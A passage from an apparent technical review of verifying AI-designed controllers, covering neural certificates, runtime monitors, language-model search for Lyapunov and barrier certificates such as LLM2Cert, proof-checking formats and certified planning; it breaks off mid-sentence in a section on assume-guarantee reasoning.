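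They tested both designs on a slippery maze of 20 × 20 cells, where a move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time. For each of eight specifications, they used one controller that always succeeds and one that sometimes fails. The value functions gave valid certificates for all eight good controllers and for none of the bad ones, which succeeded with probabilities from 2% to 83%. A conventional model checker confirmed the probabilities. These value functions were exact, so the experiment provides little evidence about learned ones.

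An example from the same paper shows how accurate a learned value function would have to be. The system follows the drone's equation, x⁺ = 0.5x + w, but with gusts of at most 0.1. It starts at 100 and takes seven steps to settle between −1 and 1, where the reward is 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is about 93.2 at the start and 94.1 a step later. The certificate is the highest possible value, 100, minus the value function, so it falls by about 0.94. If the network overestimates the first value by 0.5 and underestimates the second by 0.5, the certificate no longer falls. An error of about half a percent is therefore enough to invalidate the certificate, though one could train the network further on the states where the check fails.

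A certificate that passes the check is valid whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold, so it is safe to use an untrusted reinforcement learner to find one. But reusing the learner's value function saves only the training of a separate certificate, which was the smaller part of the work in the hardware experiments. The check is as large as before, and it also requires an invariant, which someone has to find by other means.

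### Checking only where the system goes

A drone visits only a tiny part of its state space on any one flight. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore proposes checking the certificate during operation, and only around the current state. The paper uses a Lipschitz grid to compare the size of this task with that of checking the whole state space. If each side of the space needs 100 points, a grid for six variables has 10¹² points, while a path about as long as one side needs only about 100.

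Their monitor runs alongside the controller. At regular intervals, it observes the system's state and computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short time. A verifier then checks the certificate's conditions throughout this region. If they hold, the system continues. Otherwise, the monitor raises a warning and can switch to a fail-safe mechanism, such as an emergency stop. The monitor needs no access to the controller, so it works for any network.

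The monitor must look far enough ahead for the fail-safe to work. Suppose a vehicle takes 3 seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds. A check that starts now may take up to 0.1 seconds, and the next result may not arrive for another 0.1 seconds. If that result is a warning, the vehicle still needs 3 seconds to stop. Each check must cover the next 3.2 seconds and finish in under 0.1 seconds. In general, for an observation interval ε and a stopping time h, the monitor must verify the next 2ε + h in less than ε.

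If the monitor always meets this deadline, a positive verdict guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the actual path up to now and for a further time h. This is much weaker than a proof before deployment, because nobody knows in advance whether the controller will complete its task without an alarm. After an alarm, safety depends entirely on the fail-safe. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, but a power grid has no equivalent option. The monitor can also raise false alarms, because it reacts to a violation anywhere in the predicted region, even if the system would never have gone there.

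The saving is also smaller than the comparison with a single path suggests, because the predicted region has as many dimensions as the state space, and an equally fine grid over it still grows exponentially with the number of variables. But the region is small, and so quicker to check, if the look-ahead is short and the system's movements are predictable. Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor for barrier functions made of ReLU neurons. These functions are linear within each combination of active and inactive neurons, so the monitor can check the combinations near the current state one by one. In a case study of a satellite approaching another spacecraft, they report that the monitor detected violations with minimal overhead.

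## Can language models search for certificates and their proofs?

Gradient training produces a neural network certificate with hundreds or thousands of weights. A language model can instead write a short formula that is easier to check, such as exp(25x²) for the drone in the corridor. It can also apply mathematics it learned in training, and when a proof fails, it can use the error message to revise its attempt. Its formulas can still be wrong, so they need the same kind of check as a trained network.

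### Training a model on random solutions

Nobody knows a general method for finding Lyapunov functions, and existing algorithms handle only some small polynomial systems. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to produce a Lyapunov function from a system's equations. Training requires many solved examples, and it is hard to get them by starting with a system and finding its Lyapunov function. They instead started with random Lyapunov functions and built a system to match each one.

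A small example shows why this direction is easier. Take V = x² + y², and let g be any smooth function of x and y. In the system

ẋ = −x + g·y
ẏ = −y − g·x

where the dots denote rates of change, the terms containing g cancel, and V changes at the rate −2x² − 2y². V is therefore a Lyapunov function for every choice of g. With a complicated g, the equations look difficult although the answer is known in advance.

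Alfarano and colleagues report that their transformers did better than algorithmic solvers and humans on polynomial systems and could find new Lyapunov functions for non-polynomial ones.

*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) criticises this and related methods for searching only locally. A suitable formula may still exist even if a transformer fails to find one. The paper instead optimises over the tree of symbols that makes up a formula, aiming for a global optimum. Such a search could in principle rule out all formulas of a given size, but the number of formulas grows very quickly with size.

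### BarrierBench

By 2025, researchers could use general-purpose language models to search for certificates without training them for the task. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find barrier certificates for 100 systems with one to eight variables. For 68 of the systems, the model also had to design a controller.

Their program is a CEGIS loop with a language model as the learner. It first looks for a similar system that it has already solved and shows the model that solution as an example. It tests the model's proposal at 5,000 sampled states, then passes it to SMT solvers. If a condition fails, the program tells the model which one, along with any counterexample, and the model revises the formula. The first two revisions change only the coefficients, and the next two can add or remove terms. If all four fail, the model starts again with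 a different kind of formula, and it can make up to five such attempts.

With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems, and with the full loop it solved 90. ChatGPT-4o solved 17 with a single prompt and 46 with the full loop. Of Claude's 90 solutions, 49 were correct on the first try and 27 needed at least one fresh start. The ten systems Claude did not solve had complicated combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms. Claude sometimes found no valid barrier for them, and the solvers often timed out.

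The figure of 90% makes the task look easier than it is, because some of the systems are very simple. In one published example, the equations reduce to x₁⁺ = −0.01x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.01x₁, so each step shrinks the distance from the origin to a hundredth of what it was. When Cao and colleagues later assembled their own benchmark, they left out 54 of the 100 systems as too simple, including all nine with five or more variables. In some of the 54, the controller could cancel the non-linear terms, and in others the extra variables barely interacted with the rest.

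The solvers also didn't always check the original equations. Most of them cannot handle a sine, so the program sometimes replaced it with a Taylor polynomial such as x − x³/6. A proof about the polynomial applies to the original system only if it also accounts for the difference between the polynomial and the sine.

### How LLM2Cert works

Cao and colleagues keep the exact conditions in LLM2Cert, their system of October 2026. If the solvers cannot settle a condition, a language model writes a proof for Lean's small kernel to check. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes the certificates and writes the proofs:

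1. *Proposal.* The model receives the system's equations, the starting and unsafe states, and any limits on the controller. It returns a formula, a controller if the system needs one, and an outline of why the formula should work, including bounds that a later proof could use.
2. *Obligations.* A conventional program turns the proposal into a list of proof obligations, one for each condition of the proof rule. The model cannot change these statements afterwards.
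3. *Screening.* The program tests the obligations at 5,000 sampled states. If it finds violations, it returns up to five of them and asks for a new proposal.
4. *Routing.* Each remaining obligation goes either to SMT solvers, which have 30 seconds each, or straight to Lean. Polynomial obligations go to the solvers by a fixed rule, and the language model decides about most of the others.
5. *Proof and repair.* If the solvers reach no definite answer, the model tries to write a Lean proof. After a failed attempt, it receives the type and location of the error and the part still to be proved. If it used a name that Lean doesn't recognise, it also receives similar names from Lean's mathematical library. It has up to six rounds and 15 minutes for each obligation.

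The program rejects any proof that contains Lean's placeholder for a missing step or relies on non-standard axioms. If a solver finds a counterexample or an obligation remains open, the model makes a new proposal. It can make up to five proposals per system within a total of 40 minutes.

### An obligation with a cosine

The barrier B = 1 − x₁² − x₂² from the earlier discussion of proof rules came from LLM2Cert. Its system has two control inputs, u₁ and u₂:

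ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₁
ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

The model's first answer failed because it began with "B =", while the program expected only the expression. The corrected answer set u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). It passed the screening and led to four obligations:

| Obligation | Proved by |
|---|---|
| Both control inputs stay between −1 and 1 | cvc5 (SMT solver) |
| B ≥ 0 at every starting state | Z3 (SMT solver) |
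| B < 0 at every unsafe state | Z3 |
| B rises wherever B = 0 | Lean |

All four were first given to the solvers, but the last one contains the cosine, which Z3 and Yices do not support. dReal does, but it needs a finite range for every variable, and the state space here is the whole plane. That left only cvc5, which timed out.

The model then wrote a Lean proof. On the circle where B = 0, x₁² + x₂² = 1, and B changes at the rate

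2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

Neither square exceeds 1 on the circle, so the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂² and add up to at least 1. In the third term, the bracket lies between −1.4 and −1.2, and x₁x₂ lies between −½ and ½, so the term is at least −0.7. The last term cannot be negative because a cosine is never below −1. The total is therefore at least 0.3.

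The model needed three attempts to write this in a form that Lean accepted. The first used the right approach but left out part of the name of a theorem about cosines. The error report suggested a different theorem, cos x ≥ 1 − x²/2, which works just as well here. The second attempt applied this theorem with the wrong syntax, and the third succeeded.

The proof needs only one simple fact about the cosine, which a language model can supply but the solvers failed to use. But the example doesn't show that Lean was necessary. Both variables lie between −1 and 1 on the circle, and adding these limits would have let dReal try the question without changing it. dReal would probably have succeeded, because the rate is never close to zero. A language model could therefore also help by rewriting questions for the solvers.

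### Results on 105 systems

Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on their own benchmark, DynaCertBench. They took 80 of its systems from the literature, after removing duplicates and overly simple cases from 233 entries. They made 11 more by extending known systems, for example with limits on the controller, and designed 14 new ones with five to ten interacting variables. The tasks include proving stability as well as safety. The table gives the number of systems for which each version proved every obligation:

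| Version | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full LLM2Cert | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The first row counts the full version's successes that needed no feedback, rather than the results of a separate experiment. Feedback was responsible for the other 18. The versions with only solvers or only Lean also had feedback but did worse, because a certificate fails if even one obligation is unproved. Each of them verified only one of the new systems, while the full version verified eight.

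To compare the two ways of checking directly, Cao and colleagues gave the 81 successful certificates to each of them separately, with 15 minutes for every obligation:

| Type of system | SMT solvers only | Lean only |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 41 of 41 | 30 of 41 |
| Other | 18 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

When the solvers succeeded, they took an average of 4 seconds per certificate, while Lean took nearly 10 minutes. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per obligation let them verify only one more certificate, 59 instead of 58. The full version used the solvers for 253 of the 296 obligations and Lean for the other 43.

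The language model's routing decisions added little. If the program had always tried the solvers first, only 26 obligations would have needed Lean, and 80 of the 81 certificates would still have passed. Most of the 26 concerned the condition on how the certificate changes as the system moves, which is usually the hardest to prove.

Error messages made a large difference to the Lean proofs. Cao and colleagues took 26 obligations for which the first proof had failed and let the model continue with different amounts of information:

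| Information after each failure | Obligations proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the proof failed | 1 of 26 | 874 s |
| Lean's full error output | 17 of 26 | 491 s |
| Sorted errors and suggested theorems | 21 of 26 | 407 s |

Lean's ordinary error output accounts for most of the improvement.

The full version needed about 8 minutes and 15,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for an average successful system. The token count is an underestimate, because only about two thirds of the calls to the model returned a usage record, but time and token use were clearly modest.

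### Comparison with earlier tools

Five earlier methods, including FOSSIL 2.0 and the bound-propagation method of Vertovec and colleagues, could handle at least one of 51 systems in the benchmark. Together they verified 19 of the 51 under the conditions in their own papers, and LLM2Cert verified 40 under the exact conditions. LLM2Cert failed on two systems that an earlier method had verified.

Some of the earlier methods check slightly easier conditions. For example, they may leave out a small area around the resting point, where a Lyapunov function is close to zero and rounding errors matter most. Only 11 of the 19 certificates held up under the exact conditions. Of the other eight, dReal was inconclusive on four, and four failed a stricter algebraic check. All four certificates found with bound propagation held up.

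The comparison may overstate the language model's ability, because its training data could have included published solutions to the systems taken from the literature. It verified over 80% of those systems and 57% of the new ones. But the new systems tend to have more variables, so the difference could be due to memorization, difficulty or both.

### Why the other 24 failed

LLM2Cert left 24 systems unresolved. In six cases, the model produced no usable proposal before the deadline. The other 18 reached the Lean stage, and ten of these ended because a model call or the whole run timed out. Three ended with other timeouts in Lean, three ended with invalid proof output, one hit a usage limit, and in one the model reported that it could not complete the proof.

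Therefore, 19 of the 24 runs ended because they ran out of time, which suggests that faster models or larger budgets would help. However, this count reflects only the last event in each run. In three runs, the program had also confirmed a counterexample to another obligation, so the certificate was false and could not have been proved with more time.

Success also varied with the task. LLM2Cert verified 45 of 54 safety problems and 21 of 26 stability problems, but only 7 of 13 problems that required finding a region the system never leaves. In several of these, the region also had to fit inside a small box, and the controller could apply only limited force.

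### How far ten variables go

The largest systems in the benchmark have ten variables, compared with four in the tests of neural barriers by Vertovec and colleagues. Cao and colleagues do not break down their results by number of variables, but the eight new systems they verified all have at least five.

A formula can also make the number of variables almost irrelevant. In one of the new systems, ten variables form a ring, and each of them follows

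ẋᵢ = −xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁/4 + xᵢ₊₂/(20(1 + xᵢ₊₂²))

Let V be the sum of the ten squares. The first term makes V fall at rate 2V. The second term can slow this by at most V/2 and the third by at most V/10, so V falls at a rate of at least 1.4V. The same short argument works for a ring of a thousand variables.

This works because every variable follows the same rule and its neighbours influence it only weakly. A power grid with many different generators may not have such a short proof, and the experiments with ten variables don't show how well the method would work on such a grid.

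LLM2Cert also avoids two of the main difficulties in verifying AI-designed controllers. Its systems have no randomness, so it could not handle the drone's gusts. Cao and colleagues name random disturbances as an important next step. A few systems contain a constant known only to lie within a range, and one certificate must work for every value in that range.

The benchmark also includes no controllers that are large trained networks. One pendulum has a fixed controller with a single neuron, and for the systems that need a new controller, the language model writes a short formula. This may be a good way to build controllers when a formula is enough, but the experiments checked only whether a controller met its specification, not whether it performed as well as a trained network.

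### Invariants for programs

A controller written as ordinary code may contain loops, and proving something about a loop usually requires a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds before and after every repetition. Suppose a program starts with x = 3 and repeatedly adds 7, and we want to prove that x never equals 100. A suitable invariant is that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. This is true at the start, adding 7 doesn't change the remainder, and 100 leaves a remainder of 2. The condition x ≥ 3 is also an invariant, but it doesn't rule out 100.

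The remainder works like the tank's band of depths, and the search for it can follow the same pattern. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o3-mini reads the program and proposes an invariant. An SMT solver then checks that the invariant holds at the start, still holds after each repetition and implies the desired result. An earlier system, LEMUR, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a similar way, and Fan and colleagues did much the same for circuits.

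*Quokka* (2025) examines whether invariants from language models speed up verification, which requires them to be strong enough as well as correct. It also questions whether models still need elaborate programs around them as they become more capable. In LLM2Cert, at least, feedback and combining two checkers still mattered with a 2026 model.

### What AI theorem provers could add

Writing Lean proofs was the slowest part of LLM2Cert, and AI systems have become much better at it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature*, learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, using proofs that Lean had accepted. Dalrymple preferred this kind of training signal to passing tests. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, taking up to three days on some. Two years later, LLM2Cert could use a general-purpose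 model for its Lean proofs instead of a specialised prover.

In a search for certificates, the AI must choose the statement as well as prove it, whereas an olympiad problem has a known solution and the prover only has to find a proof. Cao and colleagues point out that the AI needs a certificate whose obligations are both true and provable. Even a very strong prover cannot make up for a bad certificate, and a failed proof attempt may not reveal that the certificate is bad. SMT solvers help because they can return a counterexample.

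Research mathematics is closer in this respect, because nobody knows beforehand whether a conjecture is true. But mathematicians can choose promising questions and change them as they learn more, while an engineer needs a proof about a particular system and specification. The proofs also require different skills. The cosine example needed a few elementary inequalities and the correct names of theorems, but no deep new idea. For obligations like this, a fast and cheap prover may be more useful than one that can solve harder problems.

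Better provers would probably have helped with some of the 18 failures that reached the Lean stage, especially as LLM2Cert allowed only 15 minutes per obligation. They are less likely to replace the solvers, because Lean alone failed on 11 polynomial certificates that the solvers verified in under 2 seconds on average.

A statement about a large neural controller has to include all of the network's weights, whereas an olympiad problem fits into a few lines. Proving the statement also requires bound propagation or a similar calculation, which clever algebra cannot replace. Cao and colleagues describe recent work that defines neural networks in Lean and checks bounds for learned controllers there. With such tools, a prover could leave the calculation to a specialised program and use the resulting bounds in the rest of its proof.

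## How can different kinds of argument be joined into one checkable proof?

A proof that leaves some of its steps to a specialised calculation needs a format that can hold both. In a footnote to his 2023 list of problems, Dalrymple expected that somebody would have to create a new certificate language for this, fitted to the languages of the world model and the specification. He wanted it to support several kinds of step:

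- A *neural step* uses a trained function, such as a reach-avoid supermartingale, as the certificate for a proof rule.
- A *branch-and-bound step* divides a region into smaller ones and proves a numerical bound on each.
- A *tableau step* assumes the opposite of the claim and splits this assumption into cases until every case contains a contradiction.

To prove, for example, that a single ReLU neuron's output is at most 3 whenever its input is at most 3, a tableau starts from the assumption that the output is above 3. If the input is positive, the output equals the input, which is at most 3. Otherwise the output is 0. Both cases contradict the assumption.

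Dalrymple also wanted the trusted core to be small and fast, and named the proof systems Agda and Metamath as opposite extremes to avoid. Agda's checker is a large program. A Metamath checker can be a few hundred lines long, but Metamath proofs must spell out even simple arithmetic in tiny steps. He thought most of the certificates would probably not be proofs in dependent type theory, the kind of logic behind Agda and Lean.

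In May 2026, Ammann still listed a common language of this kind as one of the planned outputs of ARIA's programme. The language is meant to cover barrier functions, branch-and-bound, solver proofs and neural certificates, and to come with a library of results on how they combine. She also wants a database that accepts a new theorem only with its proof. Every theorem in it would then be true, provided the proof checker and its axioms are sound.

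### A proof in several pieces

Take the system

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.1x³

for |x| ≤ 1.5. The task is to prove that V = x² falls at every step, except at the resting point x = 0.

Interval arithmetic can do most of this. On a box from a to b, with a above 0, V is at least a² now and at most (0.5b + 0.1b³)² after the step. Four boxes are enough to get from 1.5 down to 0.3:

| Box | Smallest V now | Largest V next |
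|---|---|---|
| 1.09 to 1.5 | 1.188 | 1.183 |
| 0.68 to 1.09 | 0.462 | 0.455 |
| 0.38 to 0.68 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| 0.3 to 0.38 | 0.090 | 0.038 |

Replacing x with −x changes only the sign of x⁺ and leaves V unchanged, so the same four results hold for the mirror images of the boxes.

The method never finishes near 0. A box that includes 0 fails because V is already zero there and cannot be shown to decrease. A box that starts above 0 and ends at b must start above b/2, because x⁺ at b is more than b/2. Each new box therefore covers less than half the remaining distance to 0, and ten more boxes would still leave out everything below about 0.0003.

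One line of algebra closes the gap. For |x| ≤ 0.3,

|x⁺| = (0.5 + 0.1x²) · |x| ≤ 0.509 · |x|

so V falls to at most 26% of its value in a single step.

These pieces can be joined because each one shows that V(x⁺) < V(x) for every nonzero x in its region. The checker confirms each piece by its own method, then compares the end points to make sure the regions cover the whole range. If the second box ended at 1.08 instead of 1.09, the checker would have to reject the proof, because no piece would cover the states between 1.08 and 1.09. Once the range is covered, the Lyapunov theorem applies. The range |x| ≤ 1.5 is a level set of V, so no trajectory leaves it, and every trajectory approaches 0.

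For this equation, algebra alone would have been enough, because 0.5 + 0.1x² is at most 0.725 everywhere in the range. The boxes become useful when a trained network replaces the cubic term and has a simple bound only near 0. A mixed proof can also cover the small area around the resting point that some tools leave out.

### Pieces that do not fit

Joining proofs is harder if each region has its own function. For example, the system x⁺ = −x alternates between 1 and −1 forever from a start at 1. Suppose we require one function that falls at every step within the positive side and another that falls at every step within the negative side. Any two functions meet this requirement because no step stays on one side, yet the system never settles. A correct theorem must also limit how much the function value can rise when the system crosses from one region to the other.

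A checker that combines two probabilistic proofs has to add their probabilities of failure, because the two failures might never happen on the same day. If one proof shows that a robot's battery lasts with probability at least 90%, and another shows that its path stays clear with probability at least 90%, then both hold with probability at least 80%.

Some theorems combine different kinds of argument without weakening the guarantee. For example, the 2025 rule of Abate, Giacobbe and Roy combines a bound on the probability of leaving a region with a proof about what happens inside it, and the same bound then holds for the whole specification.

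*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) applies the same combination to games, in which an opponent chooses some of the moves. The proof about the inside of the region then consists of local rules: actions the controller must never take, actions it may take only finitely often, and groups of actions from which it must keep choosing. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must service a factory's machines again and again but may enter a radioactive area only finitely often. The rules leave the robot some freedom, so it can change its plans during operation without a new proof.

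### Evidence for "unsat"

When a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by substituting its values into the formula. An answer of "unsat" means that no values satisfy the formula, so there are none to substitute. Accepting that answer means trusting the entire solver, including its simplifications, shortcuts and arithmetic. *ProofSketcher* (2026), which combines a language model with a small proof checker, therefore requires a certificate from every solver call.

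Alethe is a standard format for such certificates. A proof is a list of commands, which either import assumptions from the original problem or derive clauses. A clause is a list of statements, at least one of which is true, and the last clause of the proof is empty, which is a contradiction. For example, suppose the problem defines a neuron's output r by "if y ≥ 0 then r = y, otherwise r = 0". One Alethe rule derives the clause "y ≥ 0 or r = 0" from this. If another line rules out r = 0, then y ≥ 0. For steps as small as these, the checker only has to compare each line with its stated rule.

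LFSC (Logical Framework with Side Conditions) is more flexible because the solver's developers write the proof rules themselves, including small programs for routine calculations. A general checker applies these rules, so users have to trust the rules as well as the checker.

Designers of a proof format must also decide how much detail each step contains. *Alethe* (2021) describes a format that allows both coarse and fine steps. Coarse steps are easier for a solver to produce, but the checker must be powerful enough to fill in what they leave out. The proof assistants Coq and Isabelle can rebuild Alethe proofs inside their own kernels. Coq could also import LFSC proofs from the solver CVC4 after they were translated into Alethe's predecessor.

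*PICID* (2025) presents a neural network verifier that writes its proofs in the Alethe format. These proofs can be checked by Carcara, which has far less code than the verifier and uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, so a user who wants more assurance can have the proof assistant Isabelle rebuild the proof.

### Checking a model checker

Model checkers for probabilistic systems have the same weakness. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible sources of error: ordinary bugs, unnoticed unsoundness in the algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in third-party software that the checkers call. As a remedy, the paper proposes a certificate with a number for every state.

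Take the three-state drone model again, and suppose that the drone can now also land. From the centre it lands with probability 0.5, stays where it is with probability 0.4 and drifts off-centre with probability 0.1. From off-centre, as before, it returns with probability 0.8, stays with probability 0.1 and hits the wall with probability 0.1. The certificate proposes an upper bound on the probability of a crash from each state: 0.03 at the centre, 0.14 off-centre, 1 at the wall and 0 after landing. The checker averages these bounds over the next step:

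- Centre: 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.026, which is at most 0.03.
- Off-centre: 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.138, which is at most 0.14.

Value iteration starts below the bounds, and these two inequalities ensure that no later round exceeds them, so the bounds hold. The true probabilities are about 0.022 and 0.130.

Reversing the inequalities does not prove a lower bound. A drone that hovers in one state forever never crashes, but if that state is assigned a crash probability of 1, the average after one step is also 1, so the false value passes the test. The certificate for a lower bound therefore gives each state a second number, an upper bound on the length of the shortest route to the wall. This number must be finite for every state with a positive lower bound, which rules out the hovering state because it has no route to the wall. So even this small certificate joins two kinds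 of argument, one about probabilities and one about distances.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound, and generated a verified checker from the proof. They also extended Storm, the model checker behind COOL-MC, to produce the certificates with little overhead, and used it to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. Storm can still use fast, inexact arithmetic, because any error that matters will make the check fail. The certificates make model checking more trustworthy, but they don't help it scale, because each certificate still needs a number for every state.

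### A search that leaves a proof

AI planning has gone further in joining arguments from different sources. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal, for example by loading parcels into trucks and driving them to their destinations. Anyone can check a plan by following its steps, but when a planner reports that no plan exists, users have traditionally had to trust the result. If the goal is an unsafe state, proving that no plan exists is a proof of safety, because it shows that no sequence of actions can reach that state.

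In *Certifying Planning Systems*, Eriksson (2019) developed two kinds of proof for this. The simpler one is an inductive invariant that includes no goal state, like the band of depths in the water tank. She calls it monolithic because the whole argument depends on a single set. Modern planners combine several heuristics, which estimate the distance to the goal or show that it is out of reach. Each may rule out a different part of the search space, for a different reason and in a different data format, so their results are hard to merge into one set.

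Her other method builds the proof from small statements about *dead* states, which are states that no plan passes through. These are some of its rules:

- The empty set is dead.
- The union of two dead sets is dead, and so is any subset of a dead set.
- A set S is dead if it contains no goal state and every action from S leads back into S or into a dead set.
- If the initial state is dead, no plan exists.

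For example, a robot has to deliver a parcel. It can move between two rooms, but every other action either drains its battery or drops the parcel down a shaft. One heuristic shows that the states with an empty battery are dead, because the robot needs power to deliver and nothing recharges the battery. Another shows that the states with the parcel in the shaft are dead, because nothing brings it back. So the union of the two sets is dead. Neither room is the goal, and every action from either room leads to one of the rooms or into this union, so both rooms are dead too. The robot starts in one of them, so no plan exists. Neither heuristic could have proved this alone, and the last step does not depend on how they reached their results.

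The proof must still relate sets described in different formats. One heuristic may represent its dead states as a decision diagram and another as a collection of if-then rules. The proof system allows statements that a set in one format is contained in a set in another, and the checker tests these by calculation. Some pairs of formats have no efficient test, but a plain list of states works with all the formats that Eriksson considered. Her planner lists every dead end it met, proves that each belongs to a set that a heuristic has shown to be dead, and only then uses a decision diagram of the whole list.

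She tested this on 697 unsolvable tasks, with 30 minutes for each search and four hours for each check:

| Method | Solved without proofs | Solved with a proof | Proof checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| hmax (quick estimate that ignores what actions undo) | 225 | 172 | 156 |
| Merge-and-shrink (uses a simplified model of the task) | 242 | 212 | 198 |
| h² (considers facts in pairs) | 185 | 185 | 185 |
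| Merge-and-shrink and h² together | 209 | 209 | 209 |
| Clause learning (learns from dead ends) | 388 | 388 | 387 |

All 209 proofs that combined two heuristics passed the check. The combination solved fewer tasks than merge-and-shrink alone because h² takes long to compute. The experiment therefore shows that joint proofs are practical, but not that they help solve more tasks. Writing proofs added the most overhead to hmax, because it explores states very quickly and the proof has to account for every one of them.

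For the two heuristics she tried with both kinds of proof, the joined proofs were often ten times faster to check than the monolithic ones, and in extreme cases a thousand times faster. Her monolithic certificates repeated the search state by state, whereas a joined proof can treat all the explored states as one set.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to proving that a plan is optimal. It avoids the problem of different formats by writing everything as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities such as 2a + b + c ≥ 2 where each variable is 0 or 1.

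Suppose that the best plan costs 12, and that the search has reached some state at a cost of 7. If a heuristic estimates that the goal is at least 5 further away, the search can ignore this state. To justify this, the heuristic supplies a condition on states and costs, with three proofs about it:

- The condition holds for this state at a cost of 7.
- If it holds before an action, it also holds afterwards.
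- It never holds at a goal reached for less than 12.

The search algorithm, A*, combines these conditions with the states it has explored into one large invariant, which the existing proof checker VeriPB can confirm. Since the cost of the best plan is unknown until the search ends, A* writes placeholders into the proof and fills them in at the end. Dold and colleagues calculate that producing the proof slows A* down by at most a constant factor, as long as producing the heuristics' own proofs also slows them down by at most a constant factor. They did not test this in experiments.

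Both methods follow the division of labour that Dalrymple wanted, although the planning tasks are finite and involve no chance. A neural network could choose which state to explore next without justifying its choice, but to rule a state out, it would have to supply a reason that the checker can verify. A numerical estimate alone would not be enough.

### What remains to be trusted

Computers usually store a number with about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again. A checker that uses this arithmetic could conclude that a certificate function stays the same when it rises by 1. The drone's certificate, exp(25x²), does get this large, reaching a 44-digit value at the wall.

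A checker can avoid the error by using exact fractions, or by always rounding in the direction that makes the proof harder. Rounding this way is faster but can make the checker reject a correct proof. In the second box of the cubic example, a checker limited to two decimals would round 0.455 up to 0.46 and 0.462 down to 0.46, and could no longer show that V falls.

Rounding also affects the controller. Most proofs treat a neural network as a function on exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results at every layer. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites 2020 work in which Jia and Rinard used such errors to refute claims about a network's robustness. Converting a network from one file format to another can cause larger differences. For example, some converters record only the operations of a single run and miss a branch that the network takes on other inputs.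 The proof then applies to a different function from the one deployed.

TorchLean defines the network once, inside Lean, as a graph of basic operations. Lean can evaluate the same graph with exact numbers for proofs, with 32-bit numbers to imitate the running network, or with intervals to compute bounds. Outside programs may search for better bounds, and Lean checks the resulting certificates against the graph. The proof does not cover the fast routines that run the network on a graphics card, which George and colleagues label as unverified, so anyone relying on the proof must trust that these routines compute what the graph specifies.

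A proof's size can also be an obstacle. Eriksson's monolithic certificates averaged about 530 megabytes, and the largest took up over 8.5 gigabytes. She describes how SAT solver developers dealt with the same problem. Their competition first invited proofs of "unsatisfiable" answers in 2005, in a format that spelled out every small deduction and produced huge files. Two years later it used a format that lists only the important intermediate results, and the checker derives the rest. This made the files much smaller, although they took longer to check for their size. Since 2016, the competition has required a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer.

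A longer proof can be easier to check. Eriksson's planner adds hints that identify the set containing each successor state, so the checker doesn't have to search for it. For one heuristic, the checker verified 146 of 175 certificates with the hints and 66 without them. Nobody has to trust the hints, because the checker confirms each one.

Even simple checkers contain mistakes. Planning researchers had long used two programs, VAL and INVAL, to confirm that plans work, a task that requires little more than carrying out the steps. When Abdulaziz and Lammich built a formally verified replacement in 2018, they found bugs in both programs. Eriksson's checker is unverified and relies on an outside library for its decision diagrams. A proof that draws on several tools is only as reliable as the least reliable tool whose answer it accepts unchecked. If Lean confirms nine steps but the tenth is accepted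 because a solver returned "unsat" without a proof, a bug in the solver can make the conclusion false.

In 2023, Dalrymple proposed verifying the checkers themselves in a proof assistant. He argued that this does not lead to an endless chain of checkers, because people can carry out that verification by hand. The checker for Markov decision processes shows that a checker can be verified in a proof assistant. Its users no longer have to trust Storm, but they still depend on Isabelle's kernel, on the tools that turn the verified definitions into a running program, and on the computer that runs it.

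## Can a large system be proved safe part by part?

Even a perfect checker needs a proof to check, and a single proof covering the whole of a large model may be impossible to find. The proof for the hundred drones in separate corridors was simple because the drones never affected each other. In a power grid or a line of traffic, each part affects its neighbours, so a proof about one part has to account for the others.

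*Assume-guarantee reasoning* makes the neighbours' behaviour an explicit condition of each part's proof. Each part has an assumption about what it receives from outside and a guarantee about what it sends out, and its proof shows that the guarantee holds as long as the assumption does. Amir Pnueli introduced the method in 1985. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, explain that a component is very unlikely to meet its specification in every environment, so its proof must assume some conditions.

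In their description, each part has a state, receives inputs, and sends an output that depends only on the state. To certify the part, one chooses a set of safe states and proves two things:

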